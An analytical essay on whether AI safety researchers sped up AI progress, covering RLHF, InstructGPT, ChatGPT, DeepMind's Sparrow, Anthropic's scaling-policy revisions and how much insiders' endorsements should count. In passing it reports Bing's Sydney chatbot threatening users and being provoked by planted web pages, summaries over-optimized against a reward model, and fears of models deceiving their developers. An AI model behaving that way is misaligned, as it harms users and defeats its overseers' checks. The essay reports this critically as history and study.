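Published accounts conflict on Christiano's role. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby lists him with Amodei and Irving as favoring the aggressive scaling that set off the race. Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2. His denial doesn't settle the question, since the scaling now looks bad to many of his peers, but a memo or message from the time could.

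Amodei then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. Ngo's understanding is that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Safety and competition were both reasons to build GPT-3, so no one can tell from that decision which one motivated him.

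Amodei's team also produced the scaling laws paper, which showed that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. He first wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold it back. One commenter then pointed to evidence that OpenAI had withheld the results for about six months, and another said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing them. Ngo retracted his claim, so critics' accounts of this history need checking as much as the labs' accounts do.

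How much the scaling mattered depends on when someone else would have done it. Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI, with its money and its unusual beliefs, would have set off such a race. Ngo disagrees because chips kept getting cheaper, which would have let other companies build large language models. Christiano says the bigger argument for harm by safety researchers comes not from RLHF but from "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models."

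### WebGPT and InstructGPT

By 2021 John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked mostly on reinforcement learning, was leading WebGPT, a project that let a GPT model search the internet before answering. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. The argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. Gao remembers telling everyone involved that it was obviously not a good theory of how to have an impact.

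A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web." ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback, both of which made it pleasant to use. It dropped the browsing, which was supposed to make the model honest but was unreliable. Schulman may well have believed the argument in 2021, but WebGPT's largest effect was unrelated to it.

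InstructGPT grew more directly out of Christiano's work. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over his team and improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it. The safety reason was that language models often didn't do what people asked, and Christiano still thinks fixing such basic alignment problems was valuable. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

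OpenAI reported in early 2022 that its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many. The small model was much better at producing the kind of answer people wanted, though it didn't contain more knowledge than the large one. This was a very large gain for a company selling access to models, because small models cost much less to run.

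Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation group METR, pointed out that this figure is probably inflated because OpenAI had tuned the model to its raters' preferences. Ngo at first wrote that this did not change his point much, but when a reader asked why, he conceded that correcting for it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down." InstructGPT's developers had partly checked for this problem. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, but they judged answers to the same kinds of requests.

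The result is also weaker evidence for RLHF in particular than Ngo suggests. He cites it against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well, and adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning too. But the InstructGPT paper's headline comparison was with a version of GPT-3 that had not been fine-tuned on human data, so InstructGPT's advantage came from imitation and reinforcement learning together.

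### ChatGPT and Christiano's retrospective

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In its announcement, the company said it wanted feedback on the system's strengths and weaknesses, and described the release as part of a policy of deploying AI in steps. Within two months, the chatbot had an estimated 100 million users and Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

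Christiano published his retrospective on January 25, 2023, eight weeks after the launch of ChatGPT. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now," and that imitation and cruder methods could achieve much of the same result. He added that RLHF makes AI more useful without increasing the capabilities most relevant to risk. He compared refusing to make AI do what people want in order to slow it down to lobbying against a better tax code so that the public will hate taxes more.

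Ngo complains that the first version of *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* did not even mention ChatGPT, and says the arguments read like a defense of Christiano's past self. He is right about the omission, since ChatGPT appears only in a footnote that Christiano says he added long afterward. The post also links to the InstructGPT paper without discussing its best-known result. These are odd omissions from an assessment of RLHF's effect on AI progress. But Christiano did address the subject when Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised it in the comments.

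Habryka argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that he had seen only modest differences between a version of it tuned by imitation and one tuned with RLHF. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because the public could talk to it directly and had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

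Habryka and Christiano's estimates were closer than their language suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was happy to accept that, and guessed that canceling ChatGPT's release would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as typical AI spending, with more of it going toward AGI. He worried even more about drawing Google and Microsoft into a race.

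Christiano also corrected his own objection that Habryka's method would give the causes of AI investment a combined effect far larger than the whole. He later noted that the variances have to add up, not the effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². This correction helped Habryka's case, so someone who only wanted to win the argument would have had little reason to make it.

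Both men made their estimates before most of the investment boom. If ChatGPT started the boom a year early, even 16 weeks may be too low. If GPT-4 would have started it anyway, ChatGPT brought it forward by closer to three and a half months, the time between the two releases, or less, because Google and others were working on chatbots too.

In February 2023 Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took this as evidence that chatbots without RLHF were commercially unviable. He relied on the writer Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, which Ngo later repeated as fact. Sydney was an imperfect test of this claim, because it ran on an early version of GPT-4 and could read web pages that users had planted to provoke it. Microsoft also contained the worst behavior within two weeks by limiting conversations to five exchanges,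 a crude fix of the kind Christiano had said companies would find.

In his later footnote, Christiano guesses that from 2017 to 2020 he was among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top ten. He estimates that he sped it up by a few tenths of a percent, or perhaps a few days, which is consistent because 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. He doesn't think bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week does major harm. His estimate is much more specific than most defenses of safety work at labs, though only he can say how he reached it.

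He still holds his conclusion but has conceded part of the argument for it. The objection he finds most compelling is that the work meant to follow RLHF didn't go well until models were stronger, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF. He also says that if training on human evaluations cannot lead to alignment, most of the benefits he claims for RLHF aren't real.

Habryka thought the claim that someone else would have built RLHF was too convenient. He recalled people arguing for years that their RLHF research mattered because it might not happen otherwise, while also saying it would do little for commercial AI. Christiano answered that he had always thought someone else would probably do it, and named Schulman as an example. Habryka pointed out that Schulman was himself motivated by safety. The best evidence for Christiano's view would have been a team developing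 RLHF with no ties to the alignment community, and Habryka could not think of one.

### Language models at DeepMind

When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, the few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to come from agents in virtual worlds. A team founded by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg spent some time on a huge game world called Gaia, where agents would develop intelligence by hunting and eating one another. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models.

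Irving's arrival from OpenAI changed that. According to Mallaby, Irving knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not say so, but he told his new colleagues they needed to do better. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, doubted the value of language without experience of the physical world. Irving argued that human writing already contains what people have learned from that experience.

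In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which reached 280 billion parameters. Irving then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF that DeepMind described in 2022. Safety researchers justified this work partly by arguing, as Amodei had, that good safety research needed larger models. They also argued that language models were a safer path to AGI than DeepMind's reinforcement learning agents. An agent that learns by trial and error may find a harmful strategy nobody expected, whereas a language model starts by imitating human writing and produces text that people can read.

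Sparrow did have safety results. It had 23 rules, such as not making threats, and people who tried to trick it into breaking them succeeded 8 percent of the time, about a third as often as with the model it was built on. DeepMind did not release it to the public, but Ngo says it was important for the later development of Gemini. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy, and concluded afterward, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His conclusion is some of the best evidence against Christiano's view that RLHF mattered little commercially, because he headed a rival lab and had seen his own team's model with and without it.

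Ngo thinks that anyone frightened of reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to pioneer RLHF. Alignment researchers at all three labs scaled up language models and then added RLHF, which he takes as significant evidence that the safer-path argument was insincere. But someone could consistently fear reinforcement learning and still work on RLHF. RLHF usually penalizes the model for straying too far from what it would have written before RLHF, so the model has much less freedom than an agent exploring a game.

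Later events weakened the argument, which depended on faster progress on language models keeping AI away from reinforcement learning, the method that worried people. Since 2024, labs have trained language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. Speeding up language models did, however, mean that the resulting systems reason largely in words.

Irving's effect on timing is uncertain. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and would have drawn DeepMind's attention to language models even without him, so he probably brought the work forward by months rather than years.

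### The case that the work helped

Marks defends the order of the research and its results. He agrees with Christiano that implementing RLHF was the right first step, because if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating helped or the model had only benefited from human ratings.

As for results, Marks asks critics to imagine how much worse today's AI could be. He points out that current models mostly refrain from harm, reason in readable text, and are of some use on tasks where nobody can compute a score, such as investigating an AI's behavior and reporting on it. The world would be more dangerous if models were superb at making money but useless for that kind of work.

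Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but thinks most of them were luck. Marks accepts that the distinction matters and attributes all three advantages largely to the decision to build AI from language models, so the main benefit he describes and the main harm Ngo describes come from the same decision. RLHF contributed more to models refraining from harm than to their readable reasoning, which began as a way of getting better answers.

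A commenter also challenged the comparison, arguing that a company can't sell a model that causes too much damage without facing lawsuits and regulators, so making each model behave is one of the main bottlenecks to releasing it and paying for the next. Without alignment research, companies might have released fewer models, and released them later, rather than releasing equally capable models that behaved badly. Marks's partial answer is that AI companies still compete mainly on intelligence, and very smart models are valuable even if they are not very well aligned.

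The evidence that moved Ngo most was a commenter's report that Yudkowsky, usually a harsh critic of this kind of research, had very much liked the RLHF paper. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him a bit from thinking the work "went badly in a predictable way" toward thinking it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

Another commenter corrected the report. Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper from 2020, in which Christiano's team used human feedback to train a model to summarize text. The team optimized the model increasingly hard against the reward model and had people judge the summaries. At first people liked the summaries more, but past some point they liked them less, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. Yudkowsky was pleased that the researchers had realized the method "breaks down if you load it too much" and had measured how much.

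He praised that measurement, not RLHF as a whole, so his praise supports a smaller change of mind than the first report did. It does support one of Christiano's stated reasons for the work, which was that researchers would learn more about RLHF's failures by building it than by arguing about it. They had now found and measured a failure that a severe critic considered important.

### Whether safety scores measured safety

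Labs can also point to rising scores on safety tests, but a model may do better on such a test simply because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how often this happens. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score, using principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted average that best captures the differences between models. For 26 chat models, this average captured about 71 percent of the variation in results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capabilities.

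The study found that about half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. In the table, 100 percent would mean that more capable models always scored as safer, and −100 percent would mean that they always scored as less safe.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
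| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to get harmful answers | −43% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. MT-Bench matters most for this history because it measures roughly what RLHF trains for, which is how good people judge answers to be. A lab could raise its MT-Bench score just by training a bigger model, then describe the gain as progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They think it often starts because people tend to label work as safety research when a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

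The most capable models in 2024 also came from companies that did a lot of alignment work, so the correlation could partly reflect that work. But the researchers ran the same analysis on base models, which have not yet had any chat training, and TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 70 percent with capability, and MT-Bench 64 percent. More capable models therefore tend to score higher on these tests even without RLHF. A safety method that raises a fixed model's score can still be useful, and a test with a low correlation is not necessarily a good one.

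In one of the paper's examples, Google DeepMind had cited a version of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety. That version had a 77 percent correlation with capability, and the test's creators had included it only for comparison with the version that measures bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models and found that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. This accuracy score is still often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

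Desai and colleagues also found that tests meant to measure the same aspect of safety often rank models quite differently, so a lab can look good on one test and bad on another without changing anything.

Some newer tests of how models behave, rather than what they know, seem less tied to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models misuse dangerous capabilities, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four safety tests for AI agents, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for general knowledge, it detected no link between scores on the three most widely run tests and success at ordinary agent tasks. But tests that don't track capability can still be unreliable. On one of the four, a program that called every case "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models, all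 of which could tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

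## Checking the record at Anthropic

Dario Amodei and others who led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 and the scaling laws founded Anthropic in 2021. They left OpenAI partly because they wanted a company that took safety more seriously. If the older labs raced because their leaders cared too little about the danger, Anthropic should have behaved differently. It did for its first few years, at least in what it released. Today it sells some of the most capable models in the world, which Ngo calls a "dramatic change" in strategy. Whether the strategy changed depends on what the founders had said they would do, and who they said it to.

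### What Anthropic said about the frontier

In the early days, Anthropic's leaders talked mostly about research. The Future of Life Institute introduced an interview with Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, by describing a company that would do safety research and, "down the road," create commercial value.

Anthropic's fullest public statement was *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before the company launched its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

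This explains a publishing rule and one past decision, but it contains no promise about future releases. In the same document, Anthropic argued that safety research needs frontier (the most capable) models, and that too much caution would leave careful labs far behind. Ngo writes that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention not to advance capabilities, people could have responded properly when Anthropic began pushing the frontier. Anthropic had in fact made its general wish not to advance capabilities public, but it hadn't published a rule about which models it would hold back.

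People who spoke with Amodei privately remember a firmer commitment. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." Gwern talked with Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for a rival to go first. A critic of the company reports that Nishad Singh had the same understanding. Singh is a former executive of FTX, a crypto exchange that was also an early investor in Anthropic.

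Other people recall a less strict position. A researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023 remembers a plan to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work, but no rule against leading. Some employees later said that staying behind the frontier had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck for investors in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

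These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a company can train the best model without selling it. But the people who worried about a race seem to have heard more about restraint than the investors did. The most likely explanation is that Amodei gave private assurances that several listeners took for a commitment. Nobody has produced a written promise. Gwern shared his recollection when people were already discussing Moskovitz's, so the two aren't fully independent.

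### From a research assistant to leading models

Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, described an AI assistant that its developers wanted to be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that earlier alignment researchers had lacked capable general-purpose AI to work on, and that it was now time to "tackle alignment directly." In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that the developers were inventing general assistants so that they would have something to align, rather than making an existing product safer. He finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as alignment research.

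He is right about what they built, but that paper alone probably didn't speed AI up much. Its simplest assistant was a language model with a long prompt of sample conversations, which anyone with a similar model could have tried. In 2022 a second paper applied RLHF, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT and DeepMind for Sparrow. Later that year Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with judgments by an AI model following written principles.

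Ngo thinks Anthropic gave up on finding principled ways for people to check AI and handed more and more of the checking to AI. He suspects the company now relies so heavily on AI help that it can't know whether even its current models are deceiving it. He exempts the early work of Chris Olah's team on what happens inside neural networks, which he calls scientifically valuable.

Anthropic had answered part of this criticism in 2023. It argued that RLHF was safety research because Constitutional AI and Anthropic's work on debate could not have happened without RLHF. It also hoped that other developers would invest in alignment methods if these made models more valuable. That hope is plausible, but it would apply equally to a method that greatly increased sales without doing much for safety.

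The best evidence that the founders once acted on their stated aim is that they held Claude back in 2022. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei recalls that they feared starting an arms race and that waiting was "very commercially expensive." ChatGPT's success later that year suggests he is right about the cost. The 2023 explanation emphasized safety research more than arms races, but the company could have had both reasons. Ngo also credits Anthropic for waiting.

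Anthropic's 2023 Claude models were weaker than GPT-4. In March 2024 the company announced that its Claude 3 models set "new industry benchmarks" and that the largest, Opus, beat its peers on most common tests. Defenders replied that Opus was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most of them, so the launch had matched the state of the art without advancing it much. That was harder to argue after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the company's models have often led the field since. If Anthropic ever had a rule about releasing only second-best models, it dropped the rule without announcing it.

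### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a promise about when the company would stop development. Under the policy, staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must strengthen its protections against misuse and theft, in steps called AI Safety Levels. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause development.

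The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the revisions, with reasons for most of them. In October 2024 the company doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of testing to six months, saying that the shorter interval had made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, it decided that security at the third safety level did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model at that level.

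Some revisions made the policy stricter. The 2024 version added a threshold for AI that can greatly speed up AI research, and the March 2025 version added one for AI that helps states develop weapons. Anthropic also kept the central promise, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated in its opening lines, until the rewrite of February 24, 2026, changed it.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
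|---|---|---|
| Central promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable | To carry out the company's own safety plans. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Risk to control | The risk from Anthropic's models | The risk from all developers together |
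| When Anthropic promises to delay | Whenever a model needs safeguards that aren't in place | When it has a clear lead, or when all relevant rivals have strong safety measures |

The new promises to delay cover highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic is about to build such a model and a careless rival is level with it, Anthropic has made no promise to wait, because it has no clear lead and its rivals don't all have strong safety measures. If it does have a lead, it will delay only until it no longer believes the lead is significant. The company has therefore withdrawn its promise for a close race, where stopping would set it back most. Stopping alone may also do the least good in a close race, since the careless rival would carry on.

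Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

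Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act on AI safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the protections required at the higher levels. A report by the research organization RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible."

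Anthropic also listed successes, saying that the policy had pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. The company said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Its decision not to do so counts in its favor, because a quiet redefinition would have been harder for outsiders to notice.

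Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." He didn't think unilateral commitments made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." The new policy also relies on this argument that a careful lab should lead. But Anthropic says in the policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen." It gave up the promise because it expected safety to conflict with keeping up, before any such conflict had forced it to choose.

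The complaint about governments is only partly convincing. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislature to weaken SB 1047, a safety bill that would have let the state act against a developer before a disaster. After lawmakers made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic did endorse a lighter California law, SB 53, in 2025. The political climate was hostile, especially in Washington, but Anthropic had also opposed some of the enforcement powers that might have made its own promise easier to keep.

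One of the Anthropic employees behind the revision defended it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The author points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But they concede that it had been easy to think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others didn't, adding that "Anthropic is responsible for that." As with the private assurances about the frontier, people had relied on a firmer promise than the company now says it made. This time, though, someone involved acknowledged the misunderstanding and took "significant responsibility" for the change.

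### Resignations

In August 2026 Ngo wrote in *What just happened?* that "not a single Anthropic employee has publicly resigned" over the change in strategy. He takes this as a sign of frog-boiling, in which people accept a series of small steps that they would have rejected all at once.

The resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, is the closest thing to a counterexample. In a public letter on February 9, 2026, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions," in himself, at the company and in society, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

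Sharma didn't mention the frontier, a model release or the scaling policy in his letter. Anthropic announced the new policy 15 days later, so he wasn't responding to the announcement, although he may have known that a revision was coming. The letter supports the view that commercial or other pressures were straining the company's values, but it doesn't show that he resigned over the change Ngo describes, so it doesn't refute Ngo's claim.

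Others who left around the same time gave different reasons or none. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur said they wanted to start something new. Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety, went to OpenAI to lead its preparations for severe risks. A safety researcher who moves to a rival lab is probably not protesting frontier development in general.

The lack of public resignations is weak evidence that employees gradually accepted changes they would once have opposed, because it has several other explanations. Anthropic had only a few hundred employees in early 2024, compared with thousands now, so most of today's staff joined a company that was already releasing leading models. Employees who minded may have left quietly, and some who left before mid-2024 had signed agreements not to criticize the company. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises not to impose agreements that discourage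 people from raising safety concerns publicly. Many others may have agreed with the strategy. The most informative people to ask would be those who joined in 2021 or 2022, whether they stayed or left.

### Drift or updating

On one reading of this record, each step justified the next until the company lost sight of its original aim. Safety research needed a capable model, the model needed money, the money depended on customers, and customers wanted the best model available. Once Anthropic was at the front, falling behind looked dangerous, so it could no longer promise to stop. There was a reasonable argument for each step, and nobody had to decide to join the race that the founders, in 2022, had feared starting.

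If this drift explains the record, rules should loosen shortly before they would become burdensome, usually for competitive reasons. Staff should also come to remember the original aim as vaguer than it was. The decision about insider theft, eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out, fits this pattern. So does the decision to drop the promise to pause, which had never required a long pause. Employees also insist that staying behind the frontier was never a commitment, which fits too, though they may be right.

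Amodei's public statements shifted in a similar direction. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as if alignment might be extremely hard until it had enough evidence to the contrary. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would have no way to control AI. The 2023 standard required evidence that alignment was not extremely hard, so a lack of evidence for danger would not have met it.

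On the other reading, Anthropic kept its aim and changed its methods as it learned more. It had hoped to set an example that rivals and governments would follow. Some did, but xAI did not, and the US government prioritized competitiveness. A promise to pause alone made more sense when Anthropic expected others to join it. If this reading is right, we would expect the company to explain its changes openly, keep the rules it realistically could, and sometimes accept new ones that burdened it. The 2026 announcement, the filters for dangerous requests and the new risk reports fit that expectation.

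The weak point of this account is that Anthropic had expected competition. In 2023 it warned that rapid progress could trigger races that led companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, so it could hardly have been surprised to learn that rivals were racing. The slow government response was a better reason to reconsider, because the original policy explicitly depended on government help at the higher levels.

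Each account can explain part of the record. The changes to the scaling policy look more like updating, since Anthropic published both the changes and its reasons. The move to the frontier looks more like drift, because the company never explained when or why it stopped holding back.

Marks's report that Anthropic's leaders respond to good arguments favors updating, but he adds in the same comment that if the leaders have tricked him into believing this, "they'll likely trick you too." Safety staff would give the same report whether the leaders listened to them or were just good at making them feel heard. To tell which is true, one would need to know which requests the leaders accepted when doing so required a major sacrifice, and which they refused.

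Marks also says he publishes less of his research than he used to, partly because some of it makes models more valuable and he would have to argue about releasing it with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race. In 2023, Anthropic said it kept capabilities research private to avoid speeding up AI. By Marks's account, commercial rivalry is now also a reason to keep some safety research private.

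### Amodei's proposals to pace development

In September 2026, after lab employees called in an open letter for a way to pace automated AI development, Amodei publicly called for a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation for frontier labs. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

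We wouldn't expect this from pure drift, since Amodei is asking for a law that would bind his own company. The waiting period could be a serious constraint. If new generations of models came six months apart and each helped build the next immediately, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half. The proposal also follows from the reasons Anthropic gave in February, because a company that thinks stopping alone is useless should want a rule that stops its rivals at the same time.

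But Anthropic can call for a law and keep building at full speed until legislators pass one. The plan would also leave its business intact, which a general pause might not. Amodei's opposition to a pause could be sincere, since he may think it would be unenforceable or would let someone worse take the lead. One would also expect it from a chief executive whose company listed on the stock market the same month.

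David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes companies getting regulators to serve their interests, often through rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Parts of the plan could work that way, because testing and risk assessments cost a large lab a smaller share of its revenue than a small one. But the waiting period would hold back whichever lab had just built a much stronger model, and that is more likely to be Anthropic than a startup. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the rules might make AI safer.

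Anthropic's conduct if Congress rejects the plan would be better evidence. The company could observe the 60-day wait voluntarily when it is ahead. Its own policy already requires some delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong safety case, but Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is large enough. If it keeps finding that a rival is too close behind for it to wait, outsiders will need to see the evidence for that judgment.

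## How much an insider's opinion should count

When outsiders can see a lab's evidence, they can judge it without trusting anyone who works there. More often they have only a researcher's word, and they know the researcher may own shares in the company, admire its leaders or have spent years defending its strategy.

### Motives and arguments

Rejecting a claim because of its source, without finding anything wrong with it, is the genetic fallacy. Doctors who campaigned against smoking wanted people to believe that cigarettes cause cancer, and they were right. Likewise, if an Anthropic employee argues that a pause by one lab would only hand the lead to a careless rival, the employee's stock in the company doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument fails if the rival is far behind or no more careless than Anthropic, no matter who makes it.

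David Karpf has spent years criticizing essays by technology executives, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he agrees "absolutely" with Amodei that a race driven by commercial incentives makes the risks of AI worse. He objects to letting Amodei's industry police itself. In a second piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), published in his newsletter, Karpf adds that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned," and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock listing. Amodei's motives are relevant to whether anyone should rely on him to stop the race, though not to whether racing is dangerous.

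Motives still matter to someone who examines every argument carefully, because outsiders can't check some of the premises. Anyone can follow the logic of Anthropic's rule about delaying when it has a clear lead, but only insiders know how large the lead is, so an outsider has to take that premise on trust. Motives also influence which arguments people hear. If a hundred clever people spend a year looking for reasons to go faster and nobody looks for reasons to slow down, an outsider will find several good arguments, all for going faster, and checking them won't reveal the missing arguments for slowing down.

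### Putting numbers on an endorsement

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some speed-up helps safety, and asks a researcher at the lab. The researcher knows a lot but leans toward the company's view, and would endorse the speed-up with probability 0.9 if it helps and 0.6 if it doesn't. (All these numbers are invented.) An endorsement is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times more likely if the speed-up helps than if it doesn't, so an endorsement should move the official's odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, which is a 60 percent chance.

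Ten such endorsements would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, to about 58:1, or 98 percent. But that assumes the ten researchers formed their views independently, and colleagues read the same internal documents, hear the same leaders and own the same stock. A rough correction treats *n* opinions with an average correlation of *ρ* as equivalent to this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

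With a correlation of 0.5, ten endorsements count as only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent endorsements, and raise the official's estimate to only 68 percent.

The formula is only a rough guide. Statisticians use it to calculate the precision of an average of correlated measurements, and yes-or-no opinions behave somewhat differently. Nobody has measured the correlation among lab researchers. But the formula shows how little many endorsements can add. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand endorsements count as slightly less than two independent ones, which leaves the official at 69 percent.

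An objection from the same researcher would be much more informative. They would object with probability 0.1 if the speed-up helps and 0.4 if it doesn't, so one objection lowers the official's estimate from 50 percent to 20 percent. It would take four independent endorsements to bring it back above 50. The objection is informative because the researcher is reluctant to object. If someone who enjoys arguing with management would object half the time whatever the facts, their objection wouldn't change the official's estimate.

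Here is how the same calculation works for other kinds of people:

| Who gives the opinion | Endorses if it helps | Endorses if it doesn't | Estimate after an endorsement | Estimate after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed insider who leans toward the lab | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Informed insider with no bias | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Poorly informed outsider with no bias | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
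| Informed critic who leans against the lab | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

The biased insider's endorsement is worth exactly as much as the poorly informed outsider's. The insider's objection is worth far more.

### Speaking against interest

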